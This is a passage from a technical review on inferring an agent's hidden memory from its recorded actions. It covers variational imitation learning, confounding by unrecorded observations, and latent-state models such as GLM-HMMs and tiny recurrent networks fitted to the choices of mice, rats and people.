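This is Sinha and Mahajan's scheme with a memory update that may be random. The onlooker fits the weights $\theta$, while the surroundings follow their own rules, $T$ and $O$. To get the probability of the recording, the onlooker must sum over all world states and memory states, because the recording includes neither.

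World states affect the memory only through the observations, and the memory affects the world only through the actions. Since the recording contains both, the sum splits into two factors:

$$p(o_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) = \Big[\sum_{s_{1:T}}\prod_{t} T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,O(o_t \mid s_t, a_{t-1})\Big]\Big[\sum_{m_{1:T}}\prod_{t} p_\theta(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t)\Big].$$

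Only the factor on the right contains $\theta$. In the log-likelihood, the other factor becomes an added constant, so it doesn't affect which $\theta$ fits best. *Hierarchical Variational Imitation Learning of Control Programs* (Fox, Shin and colleagues, 2019) uses the same argument to leave the environment out of its training objective.

In the tiger problem, suppose an agent listens twice, hears a growl from the left each time and opens the right-hand door. The two growls have a joint probability of 0.3725 if hearing is right 85 per cent of the time, and 0.2725 if it is right 65 per cent of the time. Given those growls, the counter that waits for a lead of two would take these actions with probability 1. A more impatient agent, which opens a door a fifth of the time when the lead is one, would take them with probability 0.8. These action probabilities don't depend on how accurate hearing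 is, so the likelihood ratio between the two agents is 1 to 0.8 at either accuracy, and the onlooker can't learn how reliable the growls are by fitting the actions.

The right-hand factor is the product of each action's predicted probability given what came before it. This is not quite the probability of the actions given all the observations, because that would use later observations to predict earlier actions. For example, a growl would prove that the agent had just listened.

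### Actions as the data

If there are too many possible memory paths to sum over, the onlooker can maximise an ELBO on that factor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t)\big] - \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1:T}, o_{t:T})\,\|\,p_\theta(m_t \mid m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\big)\Big].$$

The reconstruction term scores only the agent's actions. In an RSSM, the KL term measures what the current image adds to the prediction. Here the prediction already uses the current observation, because the agent does too, so the KL term measures what the onlooker learns about the agent's memory from its present and later behaviour. This term should be zero if the growls alone determine the count.

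### When a recurrent network is enough

Many agents, and most models of agents, update their memory deterministically, by some rule $m_t = g_\theta(m_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. If the recording is complete and the starting memory is known, only one memory path is possible. The log-likelihood, apart from the constant, is then

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid m_t),$$

and ordinary backpropagation through a recurrent network can maximise it. There is no posterior to approximate. The tiny recurrent networks that researchers fit to the choices of animals and people rely on this case.

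Gangwani, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Belief Representations for Imitation Learning in POMDPs*, use a deterministic memory of this kind. A GRU compresses the history into a code, and a policy uses the code to choose actions. The researchers train both on an expert's demonstrations, against a discriminator network that learns to distinguish the expert's pairs of code and action from the learner's. They note that if the discriminator received only the code, the GRU could make the expert and learner indistinguishable by ignoring the history and always producing the same code. They therefore also train the GRU to help predict past and future observations and actions. They call the code a "belief", but acknowledge that it is not an explicit distribution over world states.

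When the agent's updates are random, the onlooker needs a posterior over its internal state. Suppose the tiger agent misses one growl in ten. After two growls from the left, the onlooker would assign probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 to counts of two, one and zero. The agent then listens again, which the perfect counter would never do. This rules out a count of two, so the probabilities become about 0.95 for a count of one and 0.05 for zero. After a third growl from the left, the agent should open the right-hand door with probability 0.85.

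A large enough recurrent network could also learn to output that 0.85, because its inputs include the agent's earlier actions, and an unexpected pause in them means a missed growl. But its state would encode the onlooker's odds of 0.95 to 0.05, not the agent's count. Which kind of model to use therefore depends on whether the onlooker wants to predict behaviour or reconstruct the memory that produced it.

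Even with random updates, a memory with only five values doesn't require variational inference, because the filtering recursion gives the exact answer.

| | Complete recording | Some observations missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic updates | a recurrent network computes the memory | posterior needed, and the world's probabilities matter |
| Random updates | posterior needed, but the world's probabilities drop out | posterior needed, and the world's probabilities matter |

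### An onlooker who cannot hear the growls

If an observation $o_t$ is missing from the recording, the onlooker has to sum over its possible values. Because $o_t$ appears in both factors of the likelihood, the factors can no longer be fitted separately, and the onlooker also needs a model of the surroundings.

Suppose the onlooker can see what the tiger agent does but cannot hear anything. The agent follows the five-node counter and starts at zero. After it listens once, its count is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It listens again at either count, so the onlooker cannot infer the count from the second action. The third action is much more informative.

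| Count after | From the actions up to then | If the agent then opens the right-hand door | If the agent then listens a third time |
|---|---|---|---|
| first growl | +1 or −1, each 0.50 | +1 | +1 or −1, each 0.50 |
| second growl | +2 or −2, each 0.37; 0, 0.26 | +2 | 0 |

If the agent opens the right-hand door, the onlooker can infer that both growls came from the left. Smoothing uses this to infer the earlier count, which must have been +1 at the first step. The onlooker can also conclude that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, without having heard a sound. If the agent instead listens a third time, the count was zero, so one growl came from each side, but the onlooker can't tell which came first.

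How often the agent listens a third time now depends on how accurate the growls are. It does so in 25.5 per cent of games if they are right 85 per cent of the time, and in 45.5 per cent if they are right 65 per cent of the time. An onlooker who knew the agent's rule could use this frequency to estimate the growls' actual accuracy, which might differ from the accuracy the agent assumes.

This example is simpler than most because the latent state only has to include the count. Within a game, the past affects the probability of the next growl only through the count. If the agent remembered only the latest growl, for example, the latent state would also have to include the tiger's position.

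With strict rules like the counter's, the inference network also needs to see later actions. A network that used only the data up to the first growl could only guess between +1 and −1. In a game that ends after two growls, half of its samples would lead to counts at which the recorded action is impossible. The ELBO would then be minus infinity, because it includes the logarithm of the action's probability, and that probability would be zero.

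### A hidden call stack

Fox and colleagues dealt with this problem by preventing the inference network from making any choice inconsistent with the recorded actions. Their agents are computer programs whose memory is a call stack, which lists the program's unfinished procedures and how many steps each has taken. At every step, the procedure at the top of the stack takes an action, calls another procedure, or ends and returns control to its caller. The recording contains the observations and actions but not the calls. Since the model chooses calls at random, the number of possible stack histories grows exponentially with the length of the recording.

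The inference network is a second copy of the procedures, which receives a summary of the whole recording from a bidirectional recurrent network. Because calls are discrete choices, the reparameterisation trick doesn't apply, so Fox and colleagues use a noisier gradient estimate that makes well-scoring samples more likely. They compute the KL divergence at each step exactly, because estimating it from samples failed when the network gave one option nearly all the probability. The other options then almost never appeared in the samples, and the gradient pushed probability back towards them.

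One experiment compared a model that had six procedures in four levels with a four-layer LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU. Both were trained on recordings of bubble sort, a simple sorting method, on lists of up to ten integers. Averaged over three training runs, the model reproduced 76 per cent of test runs without a wrong action after training on 30 recordings, while the LSTM needed more than 70 recordings to do as well.

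A second experiment used seven short programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The procedures generally made fewer errors than the LSTM, and on some programs they made no errors with less than half as much data. They also performed better on test runs longer than any in training, except on one program. The best number of levels varied by program, with three levels giving the best result on one and the worst on another.

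Fox and colleagues also show that observations made after an action can help in training. In their example, a teacher sees a handwritten digit and indicates whether it is odd or even, sometimes wrongly. The next observation identifies the digit, too late for the teacher to use. An LSTM trained on the actions learns nothing from this late observation, because the teacher's only remaining action is to stop. The procedures could use it through the inference network, and they made fewer errors than the LSTM when there were few recordings and the teacher was often wrong. This effect can also mislead an onlooker, because a latent state inferred with hindsight may contain facts that the agent did not yet know.

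Fox and colleagues had the source code of the Karel programs, so they could have checked whether the inferred calls matched the programs' loops and branches, but they report only errors in the actions. Better generalisation to long runs suggests that the model found some of the right structure, but a different division into procedures could produce the same actions.

### Modelling flies from their own point of view

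With animals, the onlooker first has to work out what the agent observed. Teng, Le and colleagues (2019) did this in *Imitation Learning of Factored Multi-agent Reactive Models* for pairs of male fruit flies, tracked by camera in a dish at 30 frames per second. They divided each fly's field of view into 72 slices and computed the distance to the wall and to the other fly in each, whereas earlier models of mice and basketball players had used a view of the whole scene. The input also included the fly's compass direction and the position of its wings and body, but not its location in the dish. The action was a set of nine changes in direction, position, wings and body.

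The model is a VRNN. With $x_t$ for the fly's input and $y_t$ for its action,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, x_t, y_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad y_t \sim p(y_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

Because $h_t$ includes earlier samples of $z$, the fly's modelled memory evolves randomly. The researchers compared three versions, in which $z$ consisted of 120 Gaussian variables, 60 binary ones, or 60 Gaussian and 30 binary ones. Their baseline was an earlier recurrent network with a deterministic memory. This network divides each possible movement into intervals and samples from them.

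Teng and colleagues gave each model the start of a real sequence and let it continue for 200 steps. The baseline's simulated flies moved in circles at nearly constant speed. Real flies alternate between fast and slow movement and turn abruptly. The VRNNs reproduced this, although the purely Gaussian version was too erratic. The researchers then compared the distributions of six wing and body measurements in the simulated data with those in the real data.

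| Model | Distance from the real distributions, lowest to highest over six measurements |
|---|---|
| VRNN, Gaussian and binary | 1.43 to 1.61 |
| VRNN, Gaussian only | 1.67 to 1.83 |
| VRNN, binary only | 1.64 to 1.87 |
| Deterministic recurrent network | 1.83 to 1.95 |

The mixed version was closest on all six measurements. But if each distribution sums to one, as the values suggest, the largest possible distance is 2, and even the best model overlapped with the real data by only 20 to 29 per cent. This may be partly because the real flies were idle most of the time. The paper calls the model's uncertainty about future positions well calibrated, based on density plots in which the best model usually gave the flies' true positions high probability but missed one after 50 steps.

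This experiment did not test the latent state against anything inside a fly. Teng and colleagues speculate that the VRNN's advantage might mean that a fly's brain state evolves randomly, but they say they have not even begun to provide evidence for this. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of random memory, because the baseline also represented movements differently.

Using the inference network to read a fly's state has a further problem. As written in the paper, the network receives $h_t$ and $x_t$ but not the current or later actions. Since $h_t$ already depends on $x_t$, the network has no more evidence than the model uses to predict $z_t$. Training does use the current action, because it draws several samples and gives more weight to those that explain the action well. Without those weights, the network's output is a forecast of the fly's state that doesn't depend on what the fly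 does at that moment.

### Checking the latent state against what people report

People can report what they believed, and Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026) used such reports in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and intend.) The reports came from residents who had faced wildfires, including the Kincade fire in California and the Marshall fire in Colorado. After the fires, the residents answered surveys about what they had learned and done at several moments, such as when an official warned them or when they first saw flames. For each moment, they also rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they had believed six statements about damage to their home or neighbourhood, and injury or death for themselves or for other people and animals.

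The model has six binary latent variables, one for each statement. Their distribution depends on their previous values and on the latest observation, and the resident's action depends on them:

$$p(a_{1:T}, b_{1:T} \mid o_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(a_t \mid b_t)\,p_\theta(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, o_t).$$

This model also uses the agent's half of the likelihood, with $b_t$ as the memory. A large language model, whose weights stay fixed during training, converts the survey text into numerical inputs. Additional terms let the six variables strengthen or weaken one another, and with only 64 combinations, the model can sum over all of them exactly. The ELBO uses only the actions, so the residents' ratings are not used in training. At each step, the inference network receives only that step's observation and action, and it treats the six variables as independent. It has a conditioning gap because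 it can't use later actions to estimate earlier states.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with six language models and compared it with four others, which prompt a language model directly or use one to propose and weigh explanations. With Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models, the method correctly predicted 84 per cent of the residents' immediate reactions, out of four options, and 92 per cent of their final decisions to evacuate or stay. The best of the other methods reached 68 and 78 per cent. Prompting the language model directly gave 69 per cent on the final decision, but on a more balanced measure it scored exactly the same as always giving the more common answer. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the new method learned from the residents' actions and some of the others did not.

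With Qwen3-8B, the rank correlations between the six latent variables and the residents' own ratings were positive but modest, ranging from 0.18 for the resident's own death to 0.41 for damage to the neighbourhood. The residents gave their ratings after the fire, so their actions may have affected how they remembered their beliefs. Removing the link between successive steps left these correlations about as high, so they provide little evidence about whether the model describes how beliefs change. Removing the link did worsen other measures, which compared changes over time.

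The researchers also varied a setting that anchors each latent variable to the language model's understanding of its statement.

| Strength of the anchor | Correlations with the residents' ratings | Immediate reactions predicted | Final decisions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.18 to 0.41 | 84.4% | 91.6% |
| 3 | −0.26 to 0.40 | 86.8% | 84.7% |
| 0 | −0.34 to −0.23 | 87.0% | 85.6% |

Without the anchor, all six variables came out reversed, so a high value meant the resident was less worried. The model still predicted the immediate reactions slightly better than it did with the anchor. Evidently, the actions did not determine which value of a variable meant "my home is in danger", and the model got this meaning from the language model.

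Chen and colleagues also used three collections of short written stories whose text establishes what a character believes. The latent variables matched the right answer in 85 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the collection and language model. This is the only comparison with beliefs known for certain in the three studies, but the characters are fictional, and the stories have just one step, so they don't test memory.

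### When the agent saw something the log omits

An onlooker often doesn't know that a recording leaves out something the agent observed. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, recorded only on video without sound. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that a learner who receives only part of an expert's observations can draw wrong conclusions about the expert's policy. Such mistakes matter when inferring an agent's memory.

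One is to take private information for whim. Suppose a lamp above the safe door tells the tiger agent where to go, and the recording leaves out the lamp. The agent opens the correct door at once in every game, and since the tiger's position is random, its choices look like coin flips. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that this is what fitting produces in general. If $f(S)$ is the part of the situation $S$ that the recording contains, the best-fitting policy is

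$$\pi_{\text{fit}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{agent}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big],$$

the average of the agent's policy over everything the recording leaves out. In one of their examples, an expert knows which of three unlocked doors has a reward of 2 behind it, while the others cost 2 points each. A fourth door, which needs a code, gives 1 point. The expert always opens the right door and gains 2 points. The fitted policy picks one of the three at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, when an agent without the private information would do best to learn the code.

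The other error is to mistake private information for memory. In a version of the game where the tiger moves to the other door between games only 10 per cent of the time, an agent that follows the lamp and remembers nothing repeats its last choice 90 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices could explain them by a two-valued memory that switches 10 per cent of the time. Both explanations give every sequence of choices the same probability, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

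A similar problem arises when engineers train controllers to imitate experts. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies experts that act on the present situation and a hidden context, such as a target speed, which stays fixed for an episode. These experts need no memory. But because the recording omits the context, their past actions predict their next one, and a model given the history learns to rely on those actions. In a test with five levers, one of which was correct, such a model often chose a lever at random and then repeated it. After 2,000 steps of feedback, it was still right only one time in five. On a simulated running robot with a hidden target speed, a model given the last five steps did worse than one given only the current step.

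The model wrongly treated its own earlier choices as the expert's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the correct box, so someone watching can infer the prize's location from the expert's choice. But if a model of the expert picks a box itself, without information about where the prize is, its choice is not evidence of the prize's location. A model that updates on its own choice as if it were evidence will assign a probability of one to winning, when the true probability is one half.

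An onlooker who only infers an agent's state from recorded actions is right to treat those actions as evidence. Treating actions as evidence can mislead when the onlooker runs the fitted model forward to generate new behaviour, as Teng and colleagues did with their flies. If the latent state includes information that only the agent had, the model's own actions become false evidence about that information.

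Outcomes can reveal that an agent has private information. In the game with the lamp, the agent switches doors exactly when the tiger does. It could not work out when to switch by remembering earlier games, so an onlooker who also records what is behind the doors could rule out memory as the explanation. More generally, if an agent's choices succeed more often than the recorded history allows, the agent probably has information that the recording lacks. To apply this test, the onlooker needs to know how often the same choices would succeed without that information, for example from an experiment that assigns choices at random.

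Another approach gives the missing information its own latent variable. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) fits an encoder that infers this variable from a whole recording, with one decoder for how the surroundings behave and another for the expert's policy. A variable that helps predict both the surroundings and the actions is more likely to represent a fact about the world than something in the agent's memory. This works only if the fact affects the recorded surroundings.

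Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, add a complication. Some unrecorded influences affect the agent's behaviour even though the agent doesn't know about them. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using what they know about seasons and events, while fluctuating operating costs that they don't yet know also change the final price. If $u_t$ is what the staff know and $\varepsilon_t$ is the effect of the costs, the recorded action is

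$$a_t = \pi(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Persistent costs also affected earlier prices, so the price history predicts $\varepsilon_t$. A model fitted to that history will wrongly include this effect in the staff's policy. Shao and colleagues avoid the error by assuming that $\varepsilon_t$ is unrelated to anything more than $k$ steps old, then choosing the policy whose errors can't be predicted from that older history. Under their assumptions, this recovers the average action that the staff would intend given the recorded history, but $u_t$ remains unidentifiable.

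The fly and wildfire studies are both open to this kind of confounding. Fruit flies also smell and touch each other, but the inputs to Teng and colleagues' model cover only vision and the fly's own posture. A lingering scent could therefore appear in the latent state as a lasting mood. Chen and colleagues' example observations are survey items about official warnings, messages from acquaintances, and nearby flames or embers. If a resident left because the neighbours were packing their cars, the model might infer that the resident had become more afraid.

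## What have fitted models found in animals and people?

Most models that researchers have fitted to animals are far smaller than an RSSM. Their latent state takes three to five values or consists of a few numbers, and standard algorithms usually compute the likelihood exactly, so posterior collapse and the conditioning gap don't arise. It is still uncertain whether a latent state that helps to predict an animal's choices corresponds to anything in the animal.

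### Engaged and biased mice

Animals make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In rodent experiments, these "lapses" can make up 10 to 20 per cent of trials. The classic model treats lapses as independent and assumes that the animal has the same fixed probability of ignoring the stimulus and guessing on every trial.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this against a model in which inattention can last. Their GLM-HMM is a hidden Markov model in which each state has its own regression (a generalised linear model) from stimulus to choice:

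$$p(z_t = k \mid z_{t-1} = j) = A_{jk}, \qquad p(y_t = \text{right} \mid x_t, z_t = k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_t \cdot w_k}}.$$

The inputs $x_t$ are the strength and side of the stimulus, a constant that captures bias, the animal's previous choice, and the side of the previous stimulus. Each state $k$ has its own weights $w_k$. The classic lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one.

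Suppose a clear stimulus counts as +1 on the right and −1 on the left. An engaged state might have a stimulus weight of 4 and no bias, while a left-biased state might have a stimulus weight of 1 and a bias of −2. If the stimulus is on the right, the animal wrongly goes left with probability 0.02 in the engaged state and 0.73 in the biased one. One such error lowers the probability that the animal is engaged from 0.90 to 0.18. A correct response to a stimulus on the left barely changes that probability, because both states make the response very likely.

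Fitting alternates between two steps. A forward and a backward pass compute the posterior over states from the current weights, and regression then updates the weights from that posterior.

Ashwood and colleagues analyzed data from 37 trained mice of the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration whose members all run the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to indicate the side and earn water. They used only the first 90 trials of each session, when the pattern was equally likely to appear on either side. Most mice had one engaged state, in which they relied heavily on the stimulus, and two biased states, one favoring each side.

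The mouse that the paper follows in detail was engaged on 69 per cent of its 5,040 trials. It chose correctly 90 per cent of the time when engaged and about 60 per cent of the time otherwise. The probability of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so each state lasted 17 to 50 trials on average. The mouse switched states at least once in about 71 per cent of sessions, so the states did not only reflect differences between sessions.

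With three states, the model predicted held-out choices better than the lapse model in all 37 mice. Accuracy rose by only 2.8 per cent on average, but small gains add up over many trials. For the example mouse, a gain of 0.09 bits per trial makes the data from 900 test trials about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ times more probable under the three-state model. The two models can be told apart only by the order of the trials. Ashwood and colleagues describe a three-state model whose average choices at each stimulus strength are indistinguishable from those of a lapse model.

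The transition probabilities in this model are fixed, so what the mouse sees or earns cannot change its latent state. The state is therefore not a memory in Sinha and Mahajan's sense, which the agent updates from its observations and actions. The model represents the mouse's memory of earlier trials only through the previous choice and the previous stimulus.

### What precedes a switch

Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, let recent events influence the transitions. With $u_t$ for the inputs to the transition,

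$$p(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i, u_t) \propto \exp\big(B_{ij} + v_j \cdot u_t\big),$$

where $B_{ij}$ is a baseline for each pair of states and $v_j$ are the weights for moving into state $j$. The inputs include weighted averages of recent choices, stimulus sides and rewards. The researchers selected 37 of the laboratory's 123 mice and used whole sessions, including the later blocks of trials in which the stimulus appears on one side 80 per cent of the time. Nothing tells the mouse when a block changes.

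A model with four states described these mice well. Two were engaged states with a slight bias to the left or right, and two had a strong bias and put little weight on the stimulus. The mice spent about 72 per cent of their time in states biased towards the more likely side. After a new block began, they typically took nine trials to enter such a state. Letting recent events affect the transitions between states improved the fit by about 0.015 bits per trial.

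Past choices and stimuli predicted switches between left-leaning and right-leaning states. Past rewards predicted switches into the strongly biased states, and Mohammadi and colleagues tentatively attribute this to satiety. But the reward averages that fitted best cover only the last few trials, so they measure recent success better than how much water the mouse has drunk.

The paper calls the strongly biased states "disengaged", but the mice performed well in them because a bias towards the more likely side leads to more correct choices in these blocks. The latent state may therefore partly store the mouse's memory of where recent stimuli appeared, which is close to a belief about the current block. Such a memory doesn't help in the first 90 trials of a session, so "disengaged" may mean different things in the two studies.

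States can also differ in how the animal learns. In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues fitted rats' behaviour with a model whose states give different weights to several learning strategies. Le (2023) found that most mice in a task with changing rewards mixed several modes of behaviour, some resembling trial-and-error learning and others resembling inference about which option was currently better.

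### Pupils, movement and the time of day

A latent state is more credible if it predicts data the model never received. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024) fitted a GLM-HMM to the responses of 13 mice that licked left or right to classify sounds or images. The model included not responding as a third option. It correctly predicted 75.7 per cent of choices, a 10.8 per cent improvement on a model with one state. Every mouse had an "optimal" state, a disengaged state in which it mostly didn't respond, and at least one other state.

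The model received only stimuli and responses, but the researchers also recorded each mouse's pupils, face and running speed. The optimal state was most likely at intermediate pupil size, a standard sign of moderate arousal, and the disengaged state was most likely when the pupil was very small or very large. A classifier that received only the pupil, face and running measurements from just before each stimulus could tell the optimal state from the disengaged one 88 per cent of the time, and from the other states 78 per cent. The 78 per cent figure is more informative, because a drowsy mouse that fails to lick is easy to recognise without a latent-state model.

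*Diurnal rhythms of choice* (Senne, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared latent states with the time of day. Eighteen rats lived in their training boxes for weeks or months and could work whenever they liked, producing 562,645 trials. On each trial, two lights flickered at different rates and the rat had to choose the one that flashed more often.

Senne and colleagues replaced the regression in each state with a drift diffusion model, which explains reaction times as well as choices. In this model, evidence builds up at an average speed, called the drift rate, until it reaches the boundary for one of two choices. A higher boundary gives slower but more accurate decisions. The most accurate states were more common at night, when rats are active, and the least accurate around feeding time.

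Some of this may reflect the lighting rather than the rat's internal state. In a control experiment, six other rats did the same task at a fixed time of day with the lights on or off. Darkness alone raised the drift rate, presumably because the flashes were easier to see. A latent state can therefore reflect an unrecorded feature of the surroundings, as in the example of the lamp above the tiger agent's door. But lighting can't explain everything, because darkness made the rats in the control experiment faster, while the rats in the live-in boxes were slower at night.

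Changing an animal's internal state directly with a drug gives better evidence than a correlation with pupil size, although a drug can affect many things at once. *Psychedelics shift decision strategies and reconfigure orbitofrontal dynamics* (2026) describes 84 mice trained on a similar task with flashing lights and reports that psychedelic drugs changed their decision strategies.

### Recurrent networks with one to four units

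The models so far specify in advance how the past can affect a choice. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead let a network learn the rule. They fitted GRUs, the type of network that updates the recurrent state in PlaNet, to individual animals and people. Each network took the previous action, its result and the reward as inputs, and output the probability of each action. Most of the networks fitted to animals had between one and four units.

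The study covers eight data sets from six tasks. The animals were monkeys, rats and mice. In the simplest task, one of two actions is more likely to bring a reward, and the better action changes without warning. Ji-An and colleagues compared the networks with more than 30 classical models, which learn action values by trial and error or use Bayes' rule to infer hidden facts.

On all five animal data sets, the best network predicted held-out choices better than every classical model, including ideal Bayesian observers. A network with a given number of units also outperformed every classical model that carried the same number of variables from trial to trial, so the networks' advantage came from a more flexible update rule rather than a larger memory. However, the networks had many more adjustable parameters. Those with one or two units had 40 to 80 weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters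 in a classical model.

Two units were enough for the simplest task and four for the most complicated animal task. Larger networks did not do significantly better. To check whether the number of units is meaningful, the researchers simulated agents that followed known learning rules. The networks predicted these agents' choices as well as the true rules did, and the best network had as many units as the true rule had variables.

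Small networks have the further advantage that a graph can show their entire behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues plot the animal's preference, $L = \log\big(p(A_1)/p(A_2)\big)$, against how much it changes after each combination of action and reward. Take a learner with a single value and a fixed learning rate $\alpha$. Each time it chooses $A_1$ and receives a reward, its preference changes by

$$\Delta L = \alpha\,(L^* - L),$$

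where $L^*$ is the preference at which it would settle if every trial went the same way. The graph is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $L^* = 2$, a reward adds 0.6 to a preference of 0 and 0.3 to a preference of 1. A curved line means that the learning rate depends on the current preference, which a model with a fixed rate cannot reproduce.

The fitted networks revealed varying learning rates of this kind, a state-dependent tendency for the animal to repeat its choices, and new forms of value updating and choice bias. These findings describe how choices depend on the past, and they can hold even if no unit in the network matches a quantity in the brain. For example, if an animal's attention lapses at random, a GRU's state can hold only the evidence for a lapse, as with the tiger agent that misses growls.

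The networks' main drawback is that they need a lot of data. They needed 500 to 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the classical models, while experiments with people often have fewer than 200 trials per person. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large "teacher" network on all the subjects, then trained a small network for each individual to match the teacher's probabilities. For one mouse, this cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. In three tasks with 918 to 1,961 people each, networks with two to four units again outperformed classical models with the same number of variables, but the best fits needed 5 to 20 units.

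### Recovering a controller from behaviour

*Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) comes closest to the onlooker's problem in the tiger example. It fits a finite-state controller like the tiger agent's five-node counter, except that both the actions and the memory updates can be random. Fitting maximises the agent's half of the likelihood, which can have many local maxima. The algorithm therefore starts many controllers with random parameters, lets them influence one another during the search, and keeps the best.

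The researchers first tested the method on three artificial agents whose rules they knew.

- One agent adds up the digits it observes and chooses action A if the total is even and B if it is odd. From 50 recordings of 100 steps, the method found a three-state controller that reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly.
- Another enters a corridor, receives an "up" or "down" signal, ignores all later signals and follows the first one at the far end. A controller with five states matched it exactly after training on 1,000 recordings.
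- The third moves through a chemical gradient and compares its last two observations. Four states were enough, one for each possible pair.

The controller fitted to the adding agent is "exact" in that it reproduces everything the agent does, but it does not recover what the agent's memory contains. The agent keeps a running total that reaches the hundreds, while the controller stores only whether the total is odd or even, plus a starting state. For the agent in the chemical gradient, several different controllers produce identical behaviour. Nicoletti and Celani attribute this ambiguity to the task rather than the method.

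They then turned to about 4,500 trials from three rats. In each trial, a rat heard clicks from both sides and had to go to the side with more of them. The researchers fixed part of the controller's structure in advance, with some states for listening and two for the final choice. The fit improved sharply at four states, which left two for listening, "left" and "right". A click from the opposite side switches the listening state with probability $\varepsilon$, about 0.21. Averaged over these random switches, the rat's preference for the right, $\varphi$, follows

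$$\varphi_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi_t + \varepsilon\, y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is +1 for a click on the right and −1 for one on the left, and the probability of going right is $(1+\varphi)/2$. Unlike the tiger agent's net count, this memory gives more weight to recent clicks. After right, right, left, the model goes right with probability 0.54, and after left, right, right with probability 0.62.

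Adding a fifth state, for "undecided", made the switch from one side to the other more gradual and improved the fit. The resulting equations match the leaky competing accumulator, an existing theory of decisions in which two stores of evidence fade over time and inhibit each other.

Because each trial ends with a single choice, the data behind the four-state result cannot distinguish a two-valued memory with random updates from a graded memory with a random choice. A rat that stored the number $\varphi$ itself, without random switching, and went right with probability $(1+\varphi)/2$ would produce exactly the same data.

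The other animals were mice that chose between two ports, one giving water 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After each trial, the ports swapped with probability 0.02. A controller with four states reproduced both how often the mice chose the better port and how quickly they changed after a swap. The states form a line, similar to the tiger counter. A reward moves the controller towards the end for the current side, and a missing reward moves it towards the middle. The two middle states become active just after a swap. Some ordinary hidden Markov models captured the immediate effect of a reward but couldn't reproduce the mice's commitment to one port, because their states didn't depend on past actions.

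The two ends of the line may represent confidence that left is better and confidence that right is better, but behavior alone may not be enough to confirm this. *Mice exhibit stochastic and efficient action switching during probabilistic decision making* (Beron, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) shows that three accounts of behavior in a similar two-port task are mathematically equivalent. The first is a regression on past choices and rewards, the second learns the value of each port, and the third infers the better port by Bayes' rule with an added tendency to repeat choices. All three describe the mice accurately, but only the third includes a belief. Inverse rational control, which researchers have applied to monkeys, avoids this ambiguity by assuming Bayesian updates from the start.

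### Separating individuals from states

A model fitted to pooled data can mistake permanent differences between animals for states. For example, it could describe two mice with opposite, unchanging side preferences as one kind of mouse that switches between two biases. Ashwood and colleagues avoided this by fitting each mouse separately. Mohammadi and colleagues fitted the pooled data first and then each mouse, and found similar states in most of the mice.

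Fitting a model to each subject separately takes a lot of data per subject. The alternative is to give each subject $i$ a set of permanent traits $f_i$, drawn from a population, in addition to states that change over time. If the traits are known, the usual forward and backward passes infer the states exactly. But the traits are unknown, so an exact method has to average over them by repeating both passes for many possible values. Trying seven values for each of two traits takes 49 repetitions per subject in every round of fitting.

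Guo (2026), in *Anchored Variational Inference for Personalized Sequential Latent-State Models*, reduces this to one. The approximate posterior is

$$q(z_{1:T}, f_i) = p\big(z_{1:T} \mid \bar f_i, y_{1:T}\big)\, q(f_i),$$

where $q(f_i)$ is a Gaussian over the subject's traits and the "anchor" $\bar f_i$ is its mean from the previous round. The method therefore infers the states as if the subject's traits were known to equal the current best estimate. A long recording determines the traits precisely, so this costs little accuracy. Under Guo's assumptions, the loss in the ELBO per time step, compared with averaging over the traits properly, is at most a constant times $T^{-r}$, with $r$ between 0 and 1.

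The guarantee is of little use for short recordings, which need information from other subjects the most. Guo proposes averaging properly over any trait that the data leave uncertain and anchoring only the rest. So far, the evidence that the method is fast and accurate comes from simulations, not animals.

### Are there really three states, or four?

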